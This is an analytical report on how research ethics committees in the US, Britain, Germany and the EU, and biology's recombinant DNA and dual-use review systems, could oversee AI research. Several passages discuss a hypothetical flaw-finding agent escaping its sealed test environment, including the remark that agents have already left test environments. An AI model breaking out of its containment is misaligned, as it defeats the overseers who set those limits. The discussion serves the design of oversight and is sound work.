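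A laboratory that built the flaw-finding agent would quite likely submit its paper to one of these conferences. A reviewer could flag the paper even though the agent had studied only software, and the ethics committee could ask how the team had sealed the test environment and whether it had warned the makers of the programs in which the agent found flaws. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees counted harm from publishing results as well as harm from doing the research, so the committee could also consider how attackers might use the work. But if the agent had escaped during testing, the committee would find out only if the team had reported it in the paper.

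## European committees with wider remits

American boards seldom look beyond human subjects because a federal regulation defines their work. British universities write their own ethics policies, German institutions have set up separate committees for research that others could misuse, and the European Union attaches an ethics check to its research grants. All these arrangements allow reviewers, at least on paper, to consider projects without human subjects. The harder questions in Europe are whether researchers submit such projects and how much authority the reviewers' opinions have.

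### Oxford consults its researchers

At the University of Oxford, a central committee called CUREC writes the ethics policy, and its subcommittees review applications. In 2023, CUREC began to check whether the policy suited the growing number of projects that use or build AI. It read other institutions' guidance, heard outside speakers, and in March 2024 held a half-day workshop for researchers and committee members, which Kerasidou and colleagues described in December 2025. This was the first time CUREC had opened a revision of its policy to the university's researchers.

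Most participants thought that AI did not need ethical rules of its own, because researchers owe their research subjects the same protection whatever tools they use. The main doubt was about who is responsible for what a system produces if it learns in ways its makers cannot follow. Some participants replied that researchers accept this uncertainty when they choose to use AI, so ordinary accountability covers it. This reasoning works well enough for a scientist who uses an AI tool in one study, but less well for a team building a model that strangers will use for years.

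Participants wanted the level of scrutiny to depend on what the AI does in a project. A new diagnostic tool might warrant review by a full committee, while a study that uses a model to turn its findings into art might not. They recommended that the university first work out which kinds of AI research carry high or low risk, and revisit those judgments as the field changes.

CUREC is setting up a panel of specialist advisers and a register of AI studies. It is also monitoring applications to see whether "rolling review", meaning repeated checks on projects likely to change, would help. The register could be the most useful of these because it would record reviewers' decisions, and few institutions can produce such a record. But it will list only studies that reach a committee. Oxford's reviewers judge risk mainly by what could happen to participants, and research on a new training method has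 no participants.

Workshop participants made the least progress on harm to the environment and society. Some argued that the value of an AI project should be in proportion to the energy it uses. Others pointed out that researchers do not always know how much energy their projects use, and that heavy use is easier to justify in cancer research than in art. Nobody could point to guidance on who should weigh value against energy use, or on whether to do so at the ethics stage or the funding stage. Kerasidou and colleagues concede that these issues were "less easily actioned" and suggest that funders and data banks may be better placed to handle them.

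### Computing power as a reason for review

Gold and Purves (2026), in *Pushing the Limits*, tried to give committees a workable rule for environmental harm. They first searched the public websites of the Russell Group, an alliance of 24 research-intensive British universities, and found ethics policies at 22. Thirteen mentioned the environment, usually in loose terms such as "impact" (eight policies) or "care and respect" (six), and only three referred to harm. Eleven universities mentioned the environment in their misconduct rules, and three of those mentioned it nowhere else.

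The survey is small and covers what universities wrote, not what their committees do. Still, it found little guidance on when computing-intensive projects should go to review or how reviewers should judge them. A couple of universities reserve the right to stop research that has an immediate effect on the environment, but such a rule will rarely apply to emissions from a distant data centre, which build up slowly.

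Gold and Purves propose that every project answer four questions.

1. Does it need specialist hardware, such as the graphics chips (GPUs) used to train AI models?
2. Does it use cloud computing, for scale or convenience?
3. Do its algorithms need more computing or storage than ordinary desktop software?
4. Does it use services that rely on any of these, such as large language models?

Answering yes to any question sends the project to review. The reviewer looks for seven things in the application. The researchers should show that they will keep data to a minimum, that no method using less computing, or none, would work, and that they plan to use no more computing than their aim requires. They should say how long they will store the data and which outside services they depend on. They should also estimate the project's carbon emissions and reuse existing equipment where they can.

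Researchers also fill in a table showing whether the work will increase or decrease burdens such as new infrastructure and discarded equipment, now and in five and ten years. They then change every increase to "no change" and ask whether the project could still go ahead. The worked example is an invented project to build a programming tool on other companies' language models. Under this test, the team would have to rethink its data, its computing and its reliance on those companies.

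The four questions are easy to answer and would cover nearly all the AI research that American boards never see, but they would also cover a historian who asks a chatbot to tidy a transcript. Gold and Purves recognise this danger and warn that researchers may ignore rules that seem unreasonable to them. They avoid a numerical threshold because any figure is somewhat arbitrary. They cite the EU's AI Act, which treats general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, although a model trained with slightly fewer is hardly different. But every cut-off has this flaw, including "any use of a GPU", which is a very low threshold. Asking for a rough estimate of computing time, and requiring full review only for the largest projects, would also be arbitrary, but it would spare the historian a full review.

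The seven criteria mostly assess whether a project uses resources efficiently, so a project with a pointless or dangerous aim could meet all of them. The reviewer still has to weigh the environmental harm against the expected benefit, and the scheme sets no threshold at which a project should fail. Nobody has tried it yet, though Gold and Purves hope to run a pilot. Gold co-chairs a computer science ethics committee at University College London, so he knows the work and has some stake in committees doing more of it.

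After the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023, the Office for Students, England's university regulator, advised that ethics committees should keep to ethical issues and not impose requirements about research quality or reputation. A reviewer who tells a team to use a smaller model could go against this advice, since the team may argue that the larger one gives better results. Gold and Purves answer that quality and ethics overlap, because poor research wastes resources, and they fear that reviewers will lose the confidence to raise legitimate concerns. Unlike the American clause on long-range effects, the quoted guidance does not stop committees from considering downstream harm. A British committee can object that others will misuse a result, provided that its concern is the harm and not the university's reputation.

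### Germany's committees on misuse

The present German committee system grew out of a debate about bird flu research, according to Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024) in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*. In 2011 two research groups identified genetic changes that let H5N1 influenza viruses spread through the air between mammals, and critics feared that the viruses might escape or that the findings might help someone make a weapon. The German Ethics Council, which advises politicians, recommended a national law. The German Research Foundation (DFG), a major research funder, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, preferred to have scientists regulate themselves. Salloch, in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, argued that self-governance is not enough to preserve biosecurity.

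The two organisations built a system of self-regulation. In their *Recommendations for Handling Security-Relevant Research* (2014), they urged researchers to do more than obey the law. They also created a Joint Committee, which first met on 13 February 2015, according to the DFG. It helps universities and institutes set up local committees for ethics in security-relevant research (KEFs, from the German abbreviation) and leaves individual cases to them.

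The remit covers any research that could produce knowledge, products or technologies that people could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. It therefore includes downstream harm from research in every discipline, with or without human subjects. Research counts as "of concern" if the possible damage is considerable and the misuse direct, meaning that the results could cause harm without substantial further steps. How direct the misuse is depends on the skills, equipment and time it would require.

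DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung* (2026) contains the Joint Committee's model statutes, which each institution can adapt. Under these statutes, researchers should apply to their institution's committee before starting work that might be security-relevant, or as soon as they notice such a risk. The committee can also open a case itself after a tip-off, and members of the institution must then answer truthfully and hand over documents. The chair makes a first assessment within about two weeks, and the committee can then clear a low-risk project by unanimous vote. Otherwise it discusses the project formally, normally within four weeks, and may call in experts.

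The committee can approve the project, approve it with conditions, or recommend that the researchers abandon it. Its decision is not binding, but it goes to the head of the institution. Funders and publishers also increasingly ask for such opinions, so researchers who ignore one may find it harder to get funded or published. If a serious and unexpected risk appears later, the researchers must report it, and the committee can withdraw its approval. This partly answers the complaint that reviewers see AI projects too early.

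The guide offers questions rather than fixed criteria. They cover whether the work adds to the danger or others have already published comparable information, how likely and how harmful misuse would be, whether countermeasures exist, and what would be lost if nobody did the research. The Joint Committee deliberately sets no "red lines", so two committees could judge the same project differently.

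By September 2024 Germany had at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies, advising more than 300 institutions, but they handle few cases. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert count at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, about one per committee, of which nine ended in outright negative advice. The true number is higher, because only about half of the institutions' contact persons answered the latest survey, which covered 2022 and 2023. That survey found at least 30 projects, of which seven were in biology, six in engineering, two in computer science and 15 in unspecified fields. None of the cases described is identifiable as AI research.

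The closest thing to an AI case is a mock consultation in which members of the Joint Committee tried out their questions on an existing study. Researchers in that study had altered software that screens possible medicines for toxicity so that it looked for poisonous molecules instead, and it identified thousands within hours. The Joint Committee's 2022 report had already cited the study as a sign of how hard it is to limit such risks, since similar software is freely available (DFG and Leopoldina, 2022).

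In 2022 and 2023, the surveyed committees cleared at least seven projects without conditions and eleven with conditions. Some committees asked researchers to resubmit risky results before publication, to work at a higher biological safety level than the state authority required, or not to create new variants of a pathogen. The surveys do not record whether the researchers complied. Two projects received wholly negative advice, both because of the people involved. One committee saw an arms collaboration, and the other objected to Chinese partners known to work with China's military. A committee can find out who a partner is much more easily than it can predict what an unknown reader will do with a paper, and most readers of an openly published AI method are unknown.

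The committees also depend on researchers recognising when their own work is risky and knowing where to take it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the contact persons rated their committees' visibility below 50 on average. In 2022, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues surveyed 48 people who work on language technology, mostly in Europe and North America (*Thorny Roses*, 2023). About 77% called misuse somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always, and the largest group, 31.8%, did nothing to prevent it. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support. The sample is small, and people who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish the questionnaire, so the field may be less attentive than these figures suggest.

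### Ethics checks on EU grants

Any project with EU funding undergoes an ethics review, as Kaffee and colleagues note. Under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, the review starts with the application. Applicants complete a table of ethics issues that covers subjects such as human participants, personal data and animals, and has separate entries for the environment and artificial intelligence. Those planning to develop, deploy or use AI must explain whether it raises concerns about human rights and values, and how they will address them. In its guidance, the European Commission prompts them to consider discrimination, influence on human decisions, and damage to society or the environment, including damage from plausible unintended uses. Applicants also answer questions about misuse of the results in a separate security section.

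Ethics experts screen proposals that the Commission is considering for funding and refer complex or serious cases for a fuller assessment. They can clear a project, attach requirements that become part of the grant agreement, or ask for further checks during the work. If a project is ethically unacceptable, the Commission can reject it or end the grant.

This procedure comes close to combining early review, broad scope and attention to later harm, a combination that Prunkl and colleagues did not find anywhere in 2021. Unlike a German committee's conditions, the experts' conditions are also tied to funding. But the experts rely heavily on applicants' descriptions of their own projects, and applicants seeking a grant have little reason to dwell on the dangers. The procedure also misses research funded from other sources. The EU's AI Act does not fill that gap, because it does not directly cover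 scientific research.

### What Europe would do with the sample projects

A British university with the usual policy, which centres on people and their data and mentions the environment only vaguely, would probably never review the training method. Gold and Purves's questions would bring it into review because the group uses GPUs. The reviewer would find that the project saves computing. The table would also prompt a good question about whether training that needs less computing will lead people to train more models, and so use more energy in ten years' time, but it would not prompt one about fraud. In Germany, the misuse would not count as direct, because a fraudster would still have to collect data, train a model and put it to use. A cautious researcher who applied to a KEF could expect quick clearance. An EU applicant would have to describe possible misuse, but the experts would have little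 to attach a condition to.

European committees would treat the face data set very differently from American ones. British committees now commonly review projects that use data about people, so they would probably review this one even though the photographs are public. A reviewer could ask about consent and who may download the collection. A German committee could directly consider police surveillance and stalking. Misuse would take few steps, because training a face-recognition system on sorted photographs is routine, and the committee might recommend releasing the collection only to vetted institutions. The researchers' best reply would be that similar collections are already available, which the guide treats as relevant. EU experts could make restricted access a condition of the grant.

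The flaw-finding agent suits the German procedure best. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert use almost the same project as an example, an AI that finds weaknesses in routers, phones and laptops in order to defend them, but that could also improve ransomware, the malicious software used for blackmail. A committee could suggest delaying publication or sharing the most sensitive details only on request. The procedure covers the seal on the test environment less clearly, because an agent that escapes by itself is not a person misusing a result. The committee would still have grounds to ask about the seal, because the guide lists computer security among the safeguards and researchers must report serious unexpected risks. EU experts could raise both matters.

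A typical British policy would not cover the agent, because the agent studies software. Gold and Purves's questions would cover it because of its electricity use, so the reviewer would have a list of questions about carbon for a system built to break into computers. Gold and Purves encourage reviewers to go beyond the list, and a sensible reviewer would do so here. If the laboratory belonged to a company, neither the university's policy nor the German statutes would apply, and the EU's experts would review the project only if the company applied for a grant.

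## Recombinant DNA committees

In the 1970s, American biologists built a system to review recombinant DNA experiments, which had no human subjects but might produce organisms that escaped from the laboratory. Researchers joined DNA from one organism to a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and put the result into a bacterium, which copied the foreign DNA every time it divided. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, and some strains of it live in the human gut. A modified strain that escaped might therefore spread among people, and nobody knew how likely that was or what the strain would do.

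### From the moratorium to the guidelines

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself. The signatories, some of whom had invented the technique, conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

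The letter's signatories had also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people came, nearly all of them scientists. They agreed that most of the work should resume if containment matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment, from ordinary good practice, such as wearing lab coats and not eating, to air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Participants also wanted biological containment, meaning host bacteria and plasmids that could barely survive outside the laboratory. They put off a few experiments, including copying DNA from the most dangerous microbes.

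The sorting involved a lot of guesswork. For instance, DNA from mammals and birds needed stricter conditions than DNA from frogs because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The participants expected estimates of risk to be "difficult and intuitive at first", and accepted that no classification could cover every case.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had meanwhile set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which first met the day after Asilomar. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines based on the committee's work. It did so before finishing the environmental review that normally comes first, because it thought an escape was more likely without any rules. NIH admitted in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), published that September, that confidence in the guidelines rested "essentially upon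 the judgment of scientists".

### How an experiment gets approved

The guidelines are still in force, and NIH last revised them in April 2024. A researcher begins with the organism's Risk Group. Group 1 microbes do not make healthy adults ill. Group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Group 3 microbes cause serious or lethal disease that may have a treatment, and Group 4 microbes cause serious or lethal disease that usually has none. The researcher then considers what the experiment will do to the organism, since a new gene might make it more dangerous, and picks one of four biosafety levels. The class of experiment determines who must approve it.

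| Experiment | Approval needed before it starts |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe drug resistance that could make a disease harder to control | Local committee and the NIH director, after public notice |
| Copying genes for the most potent toxins, such as botulinum | Local committee and NIH's Office of Science Policy |
| Putting engineered genetic material into people | Local committee, plus other required approvals |
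| Altering microbes that cause disease, or growing more than 10 litres of culture | Local committee |
| Most work with harmless microbes | None, but the researcher registers it on starting |
| Exempt work, such as copying a bacterium's own DNA in the same species | None |

The local body is an institutional biosafety committee. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that since 1978 each committee has had to include at least two people from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community.

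Suppose a university lab wants to add a gene for a glowing protein to the tuberculosis bacterium so that it can follow an infection in cultured cells. The bacterium is in Risk Group 3, so the lab would normally work at biosafety level 3. The lab files a form giving the source of the DNA, the inserted sequence, the host and plasmid, the protein it expects to produce, and the containment. The committee checks the risk assessment, and the lab cannot start until the committee approves. To work at a lower level than the guidelines specify, the lab has to ask NIH.

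Small changes to the plan would change the requirements. If the group added resistance to a main tuberculosis drug, it would need the NIH director's approval, and NIH would first publish the proposal for at least 15 days of comment. If it moved a single tuberculosis gene into a harmless bacterium, level 2 containment would usually be enough. The form has no questions about the research's purpose or its value to society. The committee has to decide whether the containment fits the risk, which is a much narrower question than an IRB's weighing of risks and benefits.

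### How the rules loosened

The guidelines became less strict as scientists learned more. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was harmless and that inserted DNA could not make it cause disease. In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. It also enlarged the RAC, which had begun with 14 scientists, to 25 voting members, at least six of them knowledgeable in subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

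That revision also created a procedure for further changes, which anyone could propose. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and an NIH official made the final decision. According to Talbot, NIH revised the guidelines about every three months from then until 1982. It also paid for experiments to measure the risks.

The current rules tie some reductions in containment to particular tests. An influenza virus with a minority of its genes from dangerous H5N1 bird flu normally needs enhanced level 3 containment. Before lowering containment to level 2, the local committee should consider whether the virus grows less and causes milder disease than its H5N1 parent in at least two animal species.

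### Gene therapy and the end of the RAC

As fear of escaped bacteria faded in the early 1980s, the RAC moved on to gene therapy, which puts DNA into patients to treat disease. One researcher had already tried it on patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, in Israel and Italy. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, the outcry over that premature experiment helped extend RAC review to clinical trials. The RAC had been set up for research without human subjects, but it now spent its time on patients, whom IRBs already protected.

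NIH proposed abolishing the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). The committee survived with less power. Under the NIH (2002) version of the guidelines, it still had to review gene therapy trials before they enrolled anyone, but only the local biosafety committee and the IRB had to approve them. In April 2019 NIH ended that review and replaced the RAC with a committee that advises on new biotechnology in general. Local biosafety committees still approve individual experiments.

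### Reform in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, outsiders had little chance to see how these committees work. According to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), institutions must post approved minutes online for meetings held on or after June 1, 2025, and NIH publishes the committee members' names. NIH announced a wider reform in September 2025 and published a draft policy to replace the guidelines in August 2026.

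The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) covers disease-causing microbes and toxins, whether or not they have been engineered. According to NIH's summary of the changes, it would loosen the rules for low-risk work and require more disclosure. One member could approve certain low-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, which the current guidelines forbid. Institutions would have to post every incident report online, including those too minor to send to NIH. They would also have to promise in writing to comply, and NIH would have to approve that promise and renew its approval every four years. NIH asked whether Risk Groups are still useful, particularly for modified organisms. Comments closed on October 19, and NIH planned to issue a final policy in autumn 2026.

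### Did the system prevent harm?

There is little evidence on how well local committees judge experiments. ABSA International (2026), the biosafety professionals' association, surveyed people in the field in 2025 and 2026 about how NIH should change its rules. Their answers are useful for reform but cannot show how often a committee catches a dangerous experiment. Researchers should eventually be able to study the posted minutes.

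In early 1977 Axel Ullrich and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, broke NIH's rules by copying the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the RAC had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. They learned of the mistake on March 1. Their laboratory chief discussed it with NIH's deputy director, and on March 19 Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. The team then repeated the work with a certified plasmid that Cook-Deegan describes as technically inferior to the first and less safe. In May the laboratory's directors announced the result to the press without mentioning the breach. NIH's rules made a leading team throw away an important result, which few ethics committees can do, but following the rules exactly made this experiment slightly riskier.

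The 1976 guidelines also bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies adopted them, but 16 bills on recombinant DNA introduced in Congress in 1977 all failed. Some cities acted instead. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the council halted the higher-containment work at Harvard and MIT while a board of local people, including a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, studied the matter. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The board is a good precedent for including lay members, at least where the question is about containment.

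Companies could join voluntarily, and by 1983, 51 had registered their committees with NIH. Talbot does not say how many firms were doing such research, so the share that joined is unknown. Today an institution that takes NIH money for recombinant work must apply the guidelines to all its recombinant work, including privately funded projects, or risk losing the money. A company without such funding still does not have to follow them.

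Talbot, who worked at NIH, judged in 1983 that scientists had initially overestimated the hazards. After ten years and millions of modified bacteria, nobody had demonstrated any harm. That record alone doesn't show whether containment worked or there was little danger to contain. The Falmouth finding is better evidence because it concerned what the bacteria could do if they escaped, and it suggests the early rules were stricter than necessary for most experiments. Johnson, whose own organisation had halted its work, pointed out that most scientists invited to Asilomar were molecular biologists, and that the rules loosened once experts in infectious disease had more say.

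Johnson puts the halt at about seven months, from the letter until after Asilomar, while Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, counts two years, up to the NIH guidelines. Stern also notes that biologists made great progress in the meantime on reading DNA sequences and building genes artificially, so the pause redirected some of the effort. Cook-Deegan concludes that the country "stumbled into" a process that let science advance while ensuring public scrutiny and technical limits. That seems fair, although much of the benefit was political. The precautions probably prevented little disease, though nobody could have known that in 1975.

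### What would carry over to AI

Containment applies well to AI agents. A laboratory can cut an agent off from outside networks, restrict the programs it may use, and have a person approve risky steps. A team could also build an agent that depends on software available only in the laboratory, which is a rough counterpart to biological containment. A committee can inspect these measures before the work starts. The main difference is that bacteria escape through accident or carelessness, while an agent trained to find security flaws may find one in its own enclosure. Agents have already left test environments. The committee would therefore need the team to test the barriers against the particular agent being studied, much as the Asilomar participants wanted rigorous tests of weakened bacteria.

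Sorting experiments by risk carries over less well to AI research. A biologist can name the microbe, look up how ill it makes people, and find out whether a treatment exists. The Asilomar sorting was partly guesswork, but others could test the guesses in a laboratory, such as whether foreign DNA could make a harmless strain dangerous. No comparable test exists for whether a cheaper training method will lead to more fraud. AI systems are also harder to classify, because the same model may be harmless in conversation and dangerous once it has passwords and a network connection. Further training can also change its abilities during an experiment.

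An equivalent list for AI would need at least the following:

- **A unit to classify.** This would have to be the model together with its tools, its access and any planned training.
- **Classes based on measured abilities.** Examples are how hard a computer system the agent can break into, and whether defenders have a remedy.
- **Containment levels that an outsider can check**, with a level of approval for each class and an exemption for most research.
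- **A way to change the classes**, including a fresh review when training makes a system more capable during the project.

Computing power is an appealing trigger for review because it is easy to measure, and the biologists' 10-litre rule is a precedent for using scale in this way. However, the biologists never treated volume as a substitute for knowing the organism. Lists can also go out of date, even in biology. Cobb (2026) reports in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that in July 2026 the White House replaced a limited list of pathogens in its policy on high-risk research with an approach based on possible consequences.

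Such a list would suit the flaw-finding agent. A local committee could require a sealed network and evidence that it is secure, and send the project to a national body if the agent could attack targets such as power stations. The training method would be exempt. The scheme would not work for the face data set, because the project consists of releasing the data that the committee would want to contain.

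The list would also need to apply to companies. Cook-Deegan notes that when the US government stopped funding research on in vitro fertilisation, private centres continued it, and officials could no longer control or even monitor the work. An AI list enforced only through federal grants would not cover an agent at a company, even if it covered the same agent at a university.

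## Dual-use review in the life sciences

Dual-use review assesses the risk that somebody will deliberately use research results to cause harm, whereas biosafety committees check whether a dangerous organism could escape from a laboratory. Biologists have tried to judge the risk of misuse for more than twenty years, longer than researchers in any other field, so their record is a good test of whether reviewers can assess downstream harm.

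American concern grew after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the anthrax letters that followed. Until then, according to Rappert's *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014), proposals for tighter security had mostly dealt with who could obtain dangerous microbes. In 2003 a National Academies report recommended that reviewers also consider the knowledge that research could produce. It listed seven kinds of experiment, including work that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a microbe spread. The same year, 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed to change or reject papers if the potential harm of publishing outweighed the benefits. In 2004 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise on federally supported research.

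Almost any biological research could help someone do harm, so in 2007 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity defined a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern". It covers research reasonably expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The board set out who should review such research, but did not explain how to weigh future harms against benefits.

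### The H5N1 papers

In autumn 2011, two NIH-funded teams submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu, Ron Fouchier's at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands to *Science* and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin to *Nature*. Both reported altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. This work later prompted Germany's committees on misuse. The editors saw that the results might help someone make a weapon and asked NSABB whether to publish them, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The viruses already existed, so the board could advise only on what to publish about them.

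In December the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the main findings without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It thought the work was important because nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. But it judged the risk of misuse too great for full publication.

This advice was hard to carry out. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, some health officials would still need the missing details, and no authority could decide which officials should receive them, since one laboratory was Dutch and the journals had readers around the world. American policy since 1985 had also recognised only two kinds of fundamental research, open and classified. Classifying the papers was impractical because the teams had not worked in secret, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*.

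About 40 influenza researchers meanwhile began a year-long pause in such work. At a WHO meeting in February 2012, the two teams presented unpublished data, and the participants favoured eventual publication in full. The teams then revised their papers, and the US health department asked NSABB to look again. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) lists the board's tasks, which were to assess the potential for misuse, weigh the risks and benefits of releasing the results, and say how much the teams should release. Over two days in March, members questioned the teams and consulted influenza experts, journal editors and security specialists.

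The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific corrections. The majority thought neither paper would help anyone cause harm in the near future, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They expected the results to improve the monitoring of wild strains, and they feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation on influenza. They wanted a new review if either paper added information that would let someone make a virus with both properties.

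The six dissenters believed Fouchier's data showed that his viruses did spread through the air and appeared as dangerous as the natural strain, so the paper could soon help someone misuse the work. They also doubted the benefits, because natural viruses might evolve along other paths and monitoring systems could not spot a highly transmissible strain quickly enough for the mutation data to help.

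The two sides broadly agreed on the values at stake but disagreed about the facts. Even with the authors in the room, eighteen specialists could not agree on what the experiment had shown, let alone how someone else might use it. It is also hard to tell why the board went from a unanimous vote to a split one in about four months. New data may have justified the change, but one board member complained to NIH, in a leaked letter, that the process had been more about "how to get us out of this difficult situation". Both papers appeared later that year.

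All members agreed that reviewers should find such problems early in a project, and that scientists needed a way to share sensitive results with people who legitimately needed them. Michael Imperiale, one of the board's first members, was still arguing for early review in 2025. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), he called the publication stage "way too late in the process".

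### From a list to a ban

The government launched its first policy on such research the day before the board announced its new advice. The policy required federal agencies to review projects involving 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. It combined this list of agents with a list of seven experimental effects, similar to the 2003 list. Extra precautions applied only to projects that matched both lists and met the definition of concern.

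In 2014 a second policy made universities and other institutions responsible for much of the review. A researcher using a listed agent had to notify a committee called an institutional review entity, which decided whether the project was of concern and, if so, drew up a plan to reduce the risk. Guidance in 2017 added review by a federal panel for proposals likely to create more dangerous versions of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The lists let researchers find out quickly whether a project needed review, but they did not cover equally risky experiments on unlisted microbes.

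The White House tried to close that gap in May 2024 with a single policy that would send more studies to special review, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). It also encouraged institutions to oversee computational research voluntarily, including AI models that could help someone design a dangerous agent. Institutions prepared for the policy to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federally funded work that might be "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful in certain ways. The government therefore never learned how many institutions would have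 reviewed AI models voluntarily.

The replacement policy (United States Government, 2026) came in July 2026, more than ten months late. It drops the list of pathogens and covers any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can cause harm. It names seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment, and recreating one that has died out. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves such an outcome, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could seriously harm society. They may fund research that only has the potential to reach one, once a review confirms that it falls outside the ban.

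The review starts with the researcher, who must state in writing whether a proposal might be covered. If so, the researcher and the institutional review entity, which needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, analyse the risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, they also write a plan to keep it outside the banned category. A single federal body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. Its members must cover fields such as microbiology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. The institution checks funded projects every year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours. After a violation, an institution can lose its current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

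These powers are much stronger than those of the German committees, which can only advise. The standard is less clear. Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, notes that distinguishing a "substantial risk" of an outcome from the "potential" for it will often require scientific judgement. Only research in the first category is banned. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site, carried his comment and reported that the government had paused 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

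The new system is not yet fully in place. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects would stay paused until NIH set its own requirements. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up their review entities. Those with federal life-science funding must also report similar work they do with other funds, but the government only encourages companies without such funding to run equivalent checks.

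### How often reviewers found anything

Rappert collected the few figures that journals and funders had released by 2014. The table also includes Imperiale's 2025 statement that the American Society for Microbiology had never rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity.

| Reviewer | Work examined | Flagged | Refused on security grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | Sample of 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | 0 |
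| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, to the end of 2006 | Grant proposals | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Grant proposals | 2 | 0 |

The microbiology journals flagged about one manuscript in 5,300, and the Nature group about one in 2,600. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, turned down the last two proposals in the table, but because of their scientific quality rather than their dual-use risk. The microbiology society has sometimes asked authors for revisions, and editors elsewhere have persuaded authors to remove or alter details. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports that the federal panel created under the 2017 guidance reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

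These numbers could mean that the system works. Perhaps very little biology is directly useful to an attacker, and scientists deal with the dangerous part before a reviewer sees it. Rappert cites some support for this from a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, in which nearly one respondent in six had changed a project because of worries about bioterrorism. But only 16% of those approached completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to answer. In a clearer example from 2013, researchers found a new type of botulinum toxin for which no treatment existed and, after consulting federal agencies, withheld its genetic sequence from their paper.

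The same numbers could also mean that reviewers miss most of what they should catch. When David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals, only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use papers, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use". Rappert adds that the United States put billions of dollars into biodefence after 2001, much of it for research likely to raise concerns, which makes it more surprising that reviewers flagged so little.

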